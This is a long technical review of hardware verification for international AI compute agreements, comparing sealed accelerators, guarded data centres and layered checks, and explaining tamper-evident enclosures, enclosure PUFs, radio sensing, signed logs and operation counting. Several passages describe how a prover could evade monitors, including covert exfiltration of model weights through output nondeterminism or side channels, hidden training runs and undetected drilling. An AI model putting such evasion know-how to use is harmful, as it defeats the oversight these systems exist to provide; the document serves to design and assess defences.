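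Smaller enclosures avoid most of this trouble. If each accelerator has its own seal, a technician can replace a failed one whole, and can repair cables, drives and power supplies without touching a seal. On the same assumptions, the owner would replace about four accelerators per rack over four years and would not need to buy spares in advance. A sealed tray is a less economical compromise, because unless the cluster can keep using a tray with one dead accelerator, replacing the tray also removes three working ones.

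In a guarded building, technicians can repair everything as usual, but each visit is also an opportunity to tamper.

### The case for sealing the accelerator

The flexHEG design puts the accelerator and its guarantee processor inside one enclosure, though Petrie and Aarne say that several accelerators might share it. The best reason to use such a small enclosure is that the protection travels with the chip. A seal applied early in the supply chain can protect the chip through shipping, storage and resale, whereas a guarded building protects it only while it is inside and the guards remain. If a government expels the inspectors, a sealed accelerator with a tamper response could still block forbidden workloads.

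A tight boundary also makes it easier to see what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne propose placing the monitoring component on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator, an arrangement they call an interlock. The verifier then does not need to understand or trust the inside of the accelerator, or find every cable and transmitter in a large building. The checks can run on the device itself, so the developer's data does not have to leave it.

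Nobody can watch the enclosure all the time, so its owner could have months alone with it in a laboratory. That owner may be a state able to defeat the best existing enclosures. The tightest enclosures also depend on the chip maker and would take a long time to introduce.

Petrie and Aarne's quicker alternative is to replace the network card with a monitoring one, protected by an enclosure that another company could fit. They note that Amazon already puts its own network cards in NVL72 systems. Such a card would see traffic to the wider network, but not the data that accelerators exchange over the fast links within the rack. A prover could therefore run a job on 72 accelerators, and most of the traffic between them would bypass the monitor.

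### The case for guarding the building

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes the opposite view of seals. It considers full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary unlikely in the near future, if ever, because the verifier cannot know all of the adversary's methods. It therefore calls for cameras, sensors or vetted guards to watch the equipment while it is in use. Verifiers would continuously monitor the perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cables of the network taps. Other sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals and transmit only an alarm. Inspectors would check seals only occasionally, on random samples.

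Enclosing existing AI hardware is attractive because it can be done quickly. The hardware, its cooling and its maintenance can stay much as they are, and the chip maker doesn't need to help. The working paper sets a target of deployment within weeks or months, using parts that already exist, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. This approach also avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust.

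The boundary then has to control information. Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway for the cables that connect the cluster to the outside world. (Naci Cankaya also wrote the working paper, so the two proposals are not independent endorsements of the approach.) Outgoing traffic would pass through these steps:

1. The gateway overwrites the fields in each packet's header that could hide a message, using random numbers that the prover and verifier generate jointly.
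2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals little.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. A passive glass splitter gives the prover a copy of the signal to the verifier, so the prover can check that nothing else is leaving.

The verifier can later pick hashes and require the prover to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Incoming traffic goes through a similar process.

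A prover could still leak information by hiding messages in the slight differences that can arise between runs of the same model. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) even after checks that rerun the model. With 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and making the model's outputs exactly reproducible could remove most of this capacity. Faking hardware failures would be far slower. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of this size, based on the Llama 3 data, and imitating them could carry only about a kilobit a day.

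Other channels bypass the gateway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes that taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication. Signals could also leave by radio or along the power lines. The working paper considers it realistic to hold such channels below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 11 megabytes a day, or well over a million words, which might be enough for a state that wanted a forbidden model's written answers rather than its weights.

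A gateway at the edge also does not stop forbidden computation inside the building. A prover could secretly train a model and keep it there until the agreement collapsed. To catch the training as it happens, the verifier would need other checks, such as taps on the much faster links inside the cluster or an account of how the prover used the chips' time.

The monitored area can be smaller than a building. For inference, the working paper suggests units of a few hundred accelerators, with each unit having its own tapped connection. For training, the boundary must enclose the whole cluster used for the run, unless the fast links inside the cluster are tapped.

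No one has yet solved the physical security that all this requires. According to the working paper, today's high-security shielded rooms and power filters are unsuitable for mass deployment. No one has validated the gateway in hardware either. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap enough that someone should run one before states plan around the gateway.

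### The case for several layers

To avoid depending on any single boundary, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that each would back up the others.

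The argument for combining layers is persuasive mainly because they have different weaknesses. Features inside the chip give the most detailed view, but insecure chips may need replacing, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers can add taps and sensors to existing machines, but they must then infer the chip's activity from outside, with some margin of error. Using one sensor per rack instead of one per chip saves money but widens that margin. Tapping every link between accelerators would mean redesigning hardware that sits beside the chips or shares a package with them.

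The layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soon. It is unclear how well they would work against a small, loyal group, and companies may need fewer staff as AI takes over more of their research.

Enclosures have a supporting role in this plan. Baker and colleagues would put tamper-evident cases around the taps and sensors and routinely inspect a random sample of them. They also list tamper-proof server enclosures among the hardware that engineers still have to develop. They classify the flexHEG itself as a kind of network tap, so they disagree with Petrie and Aarne less than it may seem.

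The three technical layers are probably less independent than the three that rely on people. A prover left alone with the machines could attack the chip's security features, reroute a cable around a tap and feed a sensor false readings in a single visit. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies help much more than a fourth technical device in the same unguarded room would, because tampering with many machines takes many people.

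### Facts that would favour one boundary

The choice depends most on how much access the prover will allow. A guarded building works only while the verifier's people and sensors can stay. If a state would accept occasional visits but no permanent presence, the evidence has to stay with the machines between visits, which favours sealed accelerators or trays. The need to track chips that change hands or move between sites also favours sealing at that level.

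Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that if chip makers began work at the end of 2026, protected chips would replace unprotected ones in frontier development between 2030 and 2034. An agreement that had to take effect in 2027 would therefore need guarded buildings, perhaps with enclosures added to existing trays.

Better repair data could show whether sealed racks are practical. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a rack with three spare accelerators (about 4% more) would have a 95% chance of lasting four years if no more than about one in thirty hardware interruptions permanently disabled a chip. Cloud companies could check that share in their maintenance records. If it is closer to one in ten, smaller enclosures or supervised repairs look better.

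The choice would also depend on the results of attack trials. If a skilled team could open and reclose a tray enclosure in a few hours without leaving a trace, the seal would add little to the protection the guards already provide. A boundary closer to the chips would be worth its extra cost and delay if a team could send a few kilobits a second out of a guarded hall without setting off the sensors.

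## Building an enclosure that shows interference

Interference with an enclosure is detected by comparing its current condition with a record that someone the verifier trusts made when it was closed. Heat, ageing and vibration also change an enclosure, so there will always be some differences, and the designer has to decide how large a difference counts as interference. A lower threshold catches smaller intrusions but causes more false alarms.

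The table lists the main techniques, roughly from simple to demanding. A conductive mesh is a dense pattern of wires inside the enclosure's wall. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a structure whose random manufacturing differences produce a secret that is hard to copy. An enclosure can serve as a PUF.

| Technique | What the check measures | Stored reference | Sign of interference | Battery | With the power off |
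|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered seal | Number and condition of the seal | Number and photograph | Damage or a mismatch | No | Still works |
| Passive fibre-optic seal | Pattern of light from cut fibres | Photograph of the pattern | A different pattern | No | Still works |
| Active fibre-optic seal | Light pulses around a loop | The normal signal | An interruption in the log | Yes | Works until the battery runs out |
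| Camera | Images of the equipment | Earlier signed images | Unexplained activity, a gap or a bad signature | For power cuts | Works until the battery runs out |
| Conductive mesh | Resistance or capacitance | Normal value and tolerance | A value outside the tolerance | Yes | Works until the battery runs out |
| Enclosure PUF | Small differences in capacitance | Correction data, but not the key | The enclosure no longer yields the key | No | Damage shows at the next start |
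| Radio | Reflections inside the case | Initial radio response | A change above a threshold | Yes | Works until the battery runs out |

### Seals and cameras

A numbered seal closes a latch or covers a joint. The inspector records its number and photographs it, then returns to compare the number and look for cuts, scratches or glue. The seal shows interference only at the opening it closes. A server case also has vents and thin metal panels, so the inspector must check the rest of the case for holes. A matching number is weak evidence that the seal is the original if the prover can make a copy with the same number.

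Passive fibre-optic seals are harder to copy. The cable contains many thin plastic fibres, and a blade in the seal's body cuts some of them at random as it closes. Light shone into the cable comes out as a pattern of bright and dark spots, which the inspector photographs. Anyone who opened the seal would have to recreate that pattern to hide the opening. An active fibre-optic seal continuously sends light pulses around the loop and logs the time of any interruption, so the verifier can see when the seal was opened. However, it needs a battery, and its electronics need their own protection.

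A camera can watch many machines at once. Data centres already have cameras, but under a treaty the prover owns them, so the verifier needs cameras it can trust. Each one sits in a sealed housing and signs every image together with the time and a running count. The verifier can then detect a deleted image from a gap in the count and a replaced one from an invalid signature. However, the camera cannot record what happens inside a closed case, and a person standing in front of a rack can hide what their hands are doing.

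Petrie and Aarne expect seals and round-the-clock cameras to be fairly simple to adapt to AI hardware. They acknowledge that attackers can apparently defeat some older seals, but think that doing so on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide.

### Conductive meshes

A mesh turns the whole wall of the enclosure into a sensor. In the simplest version, one long track winds back and forth across the wall, and a circuit inside measures its resistance. The current stops if a drill cuts the track, and the resistance falls if the drill connects two parts of it.

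Measuring a track's resistance is a poor way to detect partial damage. Suppose a track is 10 metres long and a drill removes half its width over 0.3 millimetres. The resistance of that short piece doubles, but the total rises by only 0.003%, far less than ordinary temperature changes cause. The designer therefore has to make the tracks so fine that any hole large enough to be useful to an attacker cuts one completely.

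*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, shows how wide a hole must be before it is certain to sever a track. If the tracks and the gaps between them both have width w, the hole must be at least 3w wide, or 2w if a second layer of tracks covers the gaps. With a single layer of tracks 100 micrometres wide, any hole of 300 micrometres or more, about three times the thickness of a sheet of paper, would therefore sever a track.

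A circuit can also measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring tracks to store charge between them. A metal object near the tracks changes their capacitance even if it doesn't cut them. Measuring capacitance makes the mesh more sensitive to tampering, but also to heat and humidity.

In either case, the circuit needs a battery to keep measuring when the device is unplugged. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, a 2018 survey, notes that manufacturers have relied on battery-backed monitoring for decades.

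### The commercial benchmark

The best-known measure of such protection is FIPS 140, a four-level US government standard for cryptographic modules. At level 2, a module must show signs of tampering, for example through a seal or coating. From level 3, it must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its secrets (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021, *Anti-Tamper Radio*). Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against extreme temperatures and voltages.

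The top two levels therefore certify tamper-responsive devices. However, a module that has erased its key can no longer produce signatures, and their absence is also evidence of tampering.

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, all from IBM or a smaller company called Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about its defences. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of these devices, though an older IBM module had been publicly broken.

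More is known about an earlier IBM module, the 4765, which Immler and colleagues had in their laboratory. A flexible polymer envelope surrounds the whole circuit board. Its tracks wind across four layers and are at most 300 micrometres apart on the most sensitive layer. Opaque resin covers the envelope. The track pattern varies from device to device, so an attacker who has studied one module cannot assume the next has the same layout. Further sensors detect light inside the module.

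A rival module from HP also reached level 4, with a much simpler design. Two covers press against the circuit board, and prying them apart opens electrical contacts. The mesh in the covers is a single loop with tracks and gaps 1 millimetre wide. By the 3w rule, one layer of such tracks would be certain to detect only holes at least 3 millimetres wide. HP also sold a level 3 version, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the level 4 version also erased its secrets outside a set temperature range. A level 4 certificate is therefore only a rough guide to how small an intrusion the enclosure will detect.

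The manufacturer has to switch on the battery-powered monitoring at the factory and keep it running through shipping, when heat, cold and vibration are most likely to cause a false alarm. Suppliers typically send such modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. When the battery runs out, the module loses its secrets and nobody can confirm that the enclosure is still intact. The IBM module's specified operating range is only 10 to 35°C.

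### Deriving a key from the enclosure

An enclosure that acts as a physical unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery. Each time the device starts, it measures tiny irregularities in the enclosure and calculates its main key from them, rather than storing the key. If someone has damaged the enclosure, the measurements differ and the calculation fails, which has the same effect as erasing the key.

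One such enclosure is B-TREPID, an envelope from 2018 that *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes. The envelope is a sheet, 18.5 by 9 centimetres and about 0.3 millimetres thick, that wraps around a small circuit board in a casing. It has two layers, each with 16 copper electrodes that are 100 micrometres wide and 100 micrometres apart. Where electrodes from the two layers cross, they form a capacitor. The circuit compares these capacitors in pairs, which gives 128 differences, or cells. Measuring all of them takes about 50 milliseconds.

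The researchers measured 50 of these envelopes. They also measured 115 flat covers, a related design by Immler and colleagues made with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology. In the covers, capacitance varies between cells with a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad), while repeated measurements of the same cell vary by 1.7 femtofarads. The differences between cells are about 18 times as large as the noise, which makes it possible to extract a stable secret.

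#### A worked example

The measuring circuit reports each cell as a whole number between −10,000 and +10,000. The noise has a standard deviation of 129 on this scale. An early design divided the scale into 40 intervals, each 500 wide. The following example uses those figures with invented readings for one cell.

1. **Enrolment.** At the factory, the cell reads 1,130, which lies in interval 22 (from 1,000 to 1,500, counting from zero). The device stores a shift of +120, which moves the reading to the middle of the interval. It also picks a random secret and encodes it as 128 symbols, one for each cell. The symbol for this cell is 7. The device stores the difference w = (7 − 22) mod 40 = 25, and discards the reading and the secret.
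2. **A normal start.** The cell now reads 1,210. With the shift, this is 1,330, still in interval 22. The device calculates (22 + 25) mod 40 = 7 and has recovered the symbol.
3. **A noisy start.** The cell reads 1,430, or 1,550 after the shift, which lies in interval 23. The result is 8, which is wrong.
4. **A start after drilling.** The cell reads −3,000, or −2,880 after the shift, which lies in interval 14. The result is 39, also wrong.

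The stored number 25 does not disclose the symbol to anyone who does not know the interval. (It can leak a little, because readings near the middle of the scale are more common than extreme ones.)

An error-correcting code corrects for noise at startup. The 128 symbols contain more information than the secret needs, so the device can recover the secret even if some symbols are wrong. The threshold between noise and tampering is t, the largest number of wrong symbols the code can correct.

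A cell crosses into another interval when the noise exceeds 250 in either direction. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability is

p = 2 × (1 − Φ(250/129)) ≈ 5.3%.

The device should therefore expect about seven wrong symbols out of 128 at an ordinary start. (Garb and colleagues say that 99.99% of readings stay inside such an interval, but that would require it to extend 3.9 standard deviations on each side of its middle, and 3.9 is its full width.)

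Now suppose a drill breaks one electrode in each layer. One electrode affects 16 cells and the other affects 8, with one cell in common, so the hole disturbs 23 cells. This is 18% of the total. If a hole disturbs m cells and all of them change interval, the two kinds of error are

- false alarm: P(N > t), where N is the number of noisy cells out of 128;
- missed tampering: P(m + M ≤ t), where M is the number of noisy cells among the other 128 − m.

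Both N and M follow a binomial distribution with probability p, provided that the cells vary independently.

| Errors the code corrects (t) | False alarms | Missed, if 23 cells change | Missed, if 8 cells change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 start in 56 | 0% | 24% |
| 16 | 1 in 2,400 | 0% | 82% |
| 22 | 1 in 4 million | 0% | 99.8% |
| 25 | 1 in 350 million | 8% | Over 99.9% |

For a hole that disturbs 23 cells, a threshold of 22 works very well. A data centre with 10,000 such enclosures, each restarted daily, would have about one false alarm a year, compared with about four a day at a threshold of 16. But no threshold works well for slight damage. If only 8 cells change, even a threshold of 12 misses a quarter of the attacks and produces about 180 false alarms a day.

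Real designs have other ways to catch slight damage. The cover by Immler and colleagues checks for broken and short-circuited tracks, and derives the key only if it finds none. They designed it to detect holes of at least 300 micrometres. They think a real attack would need several holes of that size, or one of 3 to 6 millimetres, because nobody could practically open a chip's package through a single 300-micrometre hole.

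*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) gives the usual target for false failures as between one in a million and one in a billion starts. For the same 10,000 enclosures, this would mean between about four failures a year and one in 270 years. The target matters because a device that fails loses access to everything the key protected, and someone trusted has to enrol it again.

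#### Correcting noise without correcting the attack

Heat makes the threshold harder to choose because it shifts the readings of many cells at once. Garb and colleagues compared readings at 60°C with readings at 20°C and found that most cells had shifted by up to 700 on the same scale, which is more than the width of an interval. A code strong enough to correct all of these shifts might also correct the changes caused by a drill.

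Drilling leaves a different pattern from heating because it scrambles whole groups of cells that share an electrode. After the usual correction for group averages, heating widened the spread of the readings by 207, while a drill hole widened it by 787. Garb and colleagues used this difference to design a code that treats the two cases separately. They simulated which symbols a device could recover after ordinary noise and which an attacker could still recover from a drilled enclosure. The code puts random data in the positions the attacker could read, so those positions reveal nothing about the secret.

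In the best version, with eight intervals per cell, the device could rely on 102 of the 128 symbols. An attacker could read 22 of these and would have to guess the rest, which would take about 2^100 attempts. The device failed to regenerate its key in one to four of every million simulated starts at 20°C. With 32 intervals per cell, guessing would take only about 2^57 attempts, which is too few when the suspected attacker owns an AI data centre.

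These figures come from simulations based on measured covers, and the code works only between 5 and 35°C. B-TREPID's 128 cells may also be too few. Maringer and Hiller calculate that a practical design with eight intervals per cell needs at least 459 cells for 128-bit security, a common standard in cryptography. They show that 1,400 would be enough in the two attack scenarios they studied.

A PUF protects the key best while the device is off. When the device is running, the key passes along wires and sits in memory, where a fine probe might read it. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing the wires and memory where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF. They also warn that deriving the key might take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within milliseconds. An enclosure PUF therefore also needs ordinary mesh monitoring while the device is on, but that monitoring can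 use the device's own power supply.

### Measuring the interior by radio

Radio can monitor a whole server without a mesh. One antenna inside the metal case transmits, the waves bounce off everything in the case, and a second antenna receives them. Opening the lid or inserting a probe changes the reflections.

The system built by Staat and colleagues records the strength of the received signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. Let H₀ be the strength at one frequency when the system was set up, and H the strength now. The difference at that frequency is

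d = 1 − 2HH₀ / (H² + H₀²).

If nothing has changed, d is 0. If the signal has fallen to half its strength, d is 0.2, and if it has fallen by a tenth, d is about 0.006. The system averages d over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

Staat and colleagues drilled a grid of holes in the lid of a working Dell server so that a robot could insert needles. For ten days, the server alternated between idling and full load, which changed its processor temperature by more than 20°C. Before the test, the system took 300 readings of the untouched server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. The robot then repeatedly pushed a 1-millimetre-thick needle 40 millimetres deep at 117 positions.

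With the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108, so they missed 8% to 23% of the positions.

The results make the method look somewhat better than it is. The needle could enter the server at 170 positions, but the test used only 117, almost all in the region that the antennas covered well. Staat and colleagues also chose the threshold using readings from the test itself, so it might cause false alarms in another month or another server. Waves are weak close to metal walls, so the underside of the server's main board would probably be poorly protected. In an empty box, the needle became noticeable only about 10 millimetres in. All the needles were metal, and Staat and colleagues suggest that a plastic one carrying a very thin wire might be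 harder to detect.

The system also needs a battery, because it has to treat any loss of power as possible tampering. Its main advantage over a mesh is that it still works after a repair. Once a technician has replaced a part and closed the case, the system can record a new reference. Someone the verifier trusts has to be present for the recording, or the new reference might include an attacker's changes.

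Moving parts are a serious problem. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, inserted a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through 250 holes in a desktop computer. Using 7 gigahertz of bandwidth, they detected every insertion. Regulators may not allow a device to use that much radio spectrum, so the researchers also tried a 20-megahertz band. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two settings, to change how the waves travel inside the case.

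| Reflectors | Fan | Threshold set with | False alarms | Missed insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned | On | Fan off | 2% | 20% |
| Tuned | On | Fan on | 0% | 23% |

With the reflectors set at random, switching on a single fan made the system nearly useless. It either raised an alarm at most readings of an untouched computer or missed three quarters of the insertions. Tuning the reflectors to cancel the fan's effect restored the earlier performance. The tuning used only readings of the untouched computer, so an operator could do it without simulating an attack on every machine. The tuned system still missed nearly a quarter of the insertions, which is a lot, though this needle was thinner than the one in the server test and went only half as deep.

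### Fitting these methods to an accelerator

None of these tests involved an AI accelerator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust protection against tampering, possibly even by states, among the open challenges. The paper draws on an August 2024 workshop on the topic with experts in hardware security, machine learning and policy. At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h.

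Seals and cameras can be used almost unchanged, because they stay outside the machine and do not affect its cooling or cables. The other techniques must accommodate the machine's heat, connections and size.

The IBM module and the B-TREPID code both stop working reliably at 35°C, and a cover close to a busy accelerator could easily get hotter. A designer could place the mesh on the cool side of the cooling system, or have the device wait for the enclosure to cool before deriving its key. Waiting would lengthen every restart, which operators of large clusters would dislike. Enrolling each enclosure at several temperatures would be better, though nobody has shown that drill damage would still be easy to recognise.

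The connections are probably harder. B-TREPID needs only one cable to the outside, whereas an H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators and another 128 with the rest of the machine, through many parallel high-speed lines. Every connector and coolant pipe needs an opening in the mesh, and each opening needs its own protection. Enclosing several accelerators together reduces the number of lines that cross the wall but requires a much larger mesh.

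Size also affects the detection threshold. The server that Staat and colleagues tested has a surface of about 9,000 square centimetres, so covering it would take 54 sheets the size of B-TREPID, with about 6,900 cells in total. In the worked example, noise would change about 364 of these cells at each start, give or take 19, and a drill hole would add only about 22. A single key derived from the whole surface would therefore hardly reveal the hole. Each sheet would need its own key and threshold, and more sheets would produce more false alarms. With a threshold of 22 errors per sheet, 10,000 servers restarting daily would produce about 47 false alarms a year, compared with one for 10,000 single sheets.

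Radio works better for large cases because a few antennas can cover one, and it may especially suit liquid-cooled machines. Nvidia's newest fanless trays avoid the fan movement that caused the most trouble in the desktop test, and coolant in metal pipes should not affect the signal. But the metal cooling plates packed into a tray block the signal from many corners, so engineers would have to map these blind spots before anyone relied on the method.

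Existing enclosures would fit the guarantee processor much more easily than the accelerator, because the processor could be about as small and cool as the devices that B-TREPID and the commercial envelopes already protect. Enclosing only the processor would protect the signing key with fairly mature technology, but leave the accelerator and the wires between the two chips outside the enclosure.

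## Linking the enclosure to signed records of what chips and models did

A signing key lets a verifier check remotely that an enclosure is intact, without sending an inspector. If the device can hold the key only while the enclosure is intact, a valid signature is evidence of both the record's source and the enclosure's condition when the record was signed.

A key that is destroyed by a break-in also helps to date the attack. Suppose an inspector finds an ordinary seal intact in January and broken in July. The key inside still works, so the inspector can't tell which records came from an untouched device and has to distrust everything since January. If the break-in had instead destroyed the key in May, the records up to then would remain usable, and the device could not have signed any later ones.

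### A key that depends on the enclosure

The link between the enclosure and the records could work like this:

1. Once the enclosure is closed, the device generates a pair of keys inside it. Witnesses from both sides register the public key.
2. The device signs each record together with the time, a running number and a hash of the previous record.
3. If someone disturbs the enclosure, the device erases the private key or, in a PUF design, can no longer derive it.
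4. The verifier checks each signature against the registered public key and looks for gaps in the numbering.

In the flexHEG design of Petrie and colleagues, the circuits that detect tampering and erase the key are separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

A signature is only as reliable as the enclosure's tamper detection. An attacker who makes a hole too small to detect and copies the key can sign false records anywhere until the verifier finds out and removes the key from the register. Occasional inspections are therefore still necessary.

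The regular "all is well" signal could be a short signed message containing a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that the prover cannot replay an old message. A device would stop sending the signal if it lost its key, but also if a cable broke. At the hardware failure rate of the Llama 3 run, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 37 hardware interruptions a day. Many of the affected devices would restart and sign with the same key, which is good evidence that nobody had opened them. The verifier would need to investigate only the devices that did not resume signing. Until it had done so, it should treat their hours as unaccounted for, because a prover could otherwise claim a fault to hide forbidden work.

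### Observing the accelerator

A guarantee processor can attest only to what it can observe. The table lists five data sources that Petrie and Aarne propose, with the main weakness of each.

| Source | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The weights and other data in use | A component on the route could falsify the reading |
| Instructions | The operations the chip was told to perform | Useful only if the chip carries them out as sent |
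| Network traffic | How accelerators share a job | Misses work that stays inside one chip |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations and memory accesses | The accelerator itself supplies them |
| Power | The rough amount and type of work | Different workloads can draw similar power |

Using several sources is safer because a prover would have to falsify all of them consistently. But Nvidia's security features block two of them. Its accelerators have a protected mode called confidential computing, which Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 stopped other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory directly. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the full mode also switches off the performance counters, since they could reveal a customer's work. A guarantee processor would need exceptions to both restrictions,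 which probably only Nvidia could provide.

The processor could also check the accelerator's work by repeating some of it. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be about as powerful as one of the 192 computing blocks on a Blackwell chip. It could then recompute about one result in 192, chosen at random after the accelerator had produced them. If a prover falsified n results, the chance of catching at least one would be

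1 − (1 − 1/192)^n.

This reaches 95% at 574 false results, a tiny number for a large training run. But the check fails if the prover can give the processor false memory contents that match the false results.

The guarantee processor could be a core that is already on the accelerator. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each accelerator, and some of them have full access to its memory. Reprogramming them would be faster than adding hardware, and an attacker would find it hard to alter signals that stay inside the chip. But a rival state would have trouble auditing cores inside a proprietary accelerator. A dedicated processor could be much simpler, and its designers could publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets.

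### The interlock and the cost of encryption

In the interlock design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure, so the accelerator can exchange data only with devices that have the right keys. Petrie and Aarne describe how a cluster would set these up:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
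2. Each guarantee processor looks up its partners' public keys, either in a local list or through an outside authority that can approve or refuse the connection.
3. It generates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each approved partner and sends the copies out.
4. The partners decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follows.

This gives the guarantee processors a reliable map of the cluster, and an operator could not secretly join two clusters through these links. Each sender uses one session key for all its partners, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. A single compromised device could therefore read what its partners send and forge messages in their names. Petrie and Aarne suggest limiting forgery by having each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its private key.

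Encryption takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne base their estimates for an H100 on AES-256-GCM, a standard method that keeps data secret and also reveals any change to it. They allow about 50 operations per byte for encryption and half as many again for detecting changes, or 75 in total. The chip can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so the share it needs is

bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15).

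| Connection | Data per second | Encryption operations per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to memory | 3,000 GB | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11.4% |
| NVLink, the fast links between accelerators | 900 GB | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| PCIe, the link to the rest of the machine | 128 GB | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |

(The published calculation for PCIe uses the memory figure of 3,000 GB by mistake. The stated result of 0.5% matches the 128 GB that Petrie and Aarne give elsewhere.)

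These figures are only a rough guide to how large a dedicated encryption circuit would have to be. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second only when multiplying matrices, and its matrix circuits can't run AES, so encrypting in software on the chip would use more of its computing capacity than the figures suggest.

Newer measurements suggest that the slowdown is manageable for some uses. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests on a server with Blackwell Ultra accelerators. Switching on confidential computing slowed a large language model's output by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and input length. The tests covered only inference. The slowdown could be different for training, which moves much more data between chips.

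### Counting operations across many accelerators

A limit on training compute applies to all the operations that went into a model, wherever they took place. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training, while using all of it for one training run. A developer could also present one long run as several unrelated ones. An interlock could expose both deceptions by recording which chips contributed to each piece of data.

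The most detailed record would list every operation in order. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about ten kernels (small programs) a second and that describing each takes a kilobyte. Ten a second looks low, because a single pass through a model with 100 layers can take hundreds of kernels. Even at that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would add a gigabyte to the record every second, too much for each device to keep its own copy. A much smaller record is enough for a limit on total operations.

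The obvious small record is a single running total, but this counts some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B with a total of 2,000. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne avoid the error by keeping a separate count for each source:

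| Event | Log at A | Log at B | Single total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty | 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 5,000 (wrong) |

The full procedure is short:

1. Every accelerator restarts, which clears old data from its memory. Its interlock creates a new session number with a count of zero.
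2. Each interlock attaches its whole log to any data it sends.
3. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are new to it. For a source already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Keeping the higher count works because counts only rise, so the higher one is more recent. The sum of the log is the number of operations that could have influenced the data.

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number, 12 for the count and one bit for the type of source. A million sources therefore take about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. A network card that handles 800 gigabits a second could send this log in 0.3 milliseconds. The log would add little to a transfer of several gigabytes, but it would make a one-megabyte message about thirty times larger. In very large clusters, intermediate devices might have to combine the counts of whole groups of accelerators.

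When training is finished, the guarantee processors can sign a statement that it took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or how the developer trained the model.

#### Ways to hide operations

A prover could hide earlier work by bringing it in from outside. For example, weights from a previous run might enter the cluster disguised as training data, and the count would restart from zero. The interlock can hash all incoming data and log the hash, so that an auditor can later confirm that they inspected the matching data. Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, as long as the log keeps a total.

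The interlock could instead accept only data that had existed for some time, as shown by an earlier hash from an auditor or on a public blockchain. Petrie and Aarne consider a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months. Reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or at least 27 months. (They give 30 months, which counts ten delays.) The delays would slow a violation but not prevent it.

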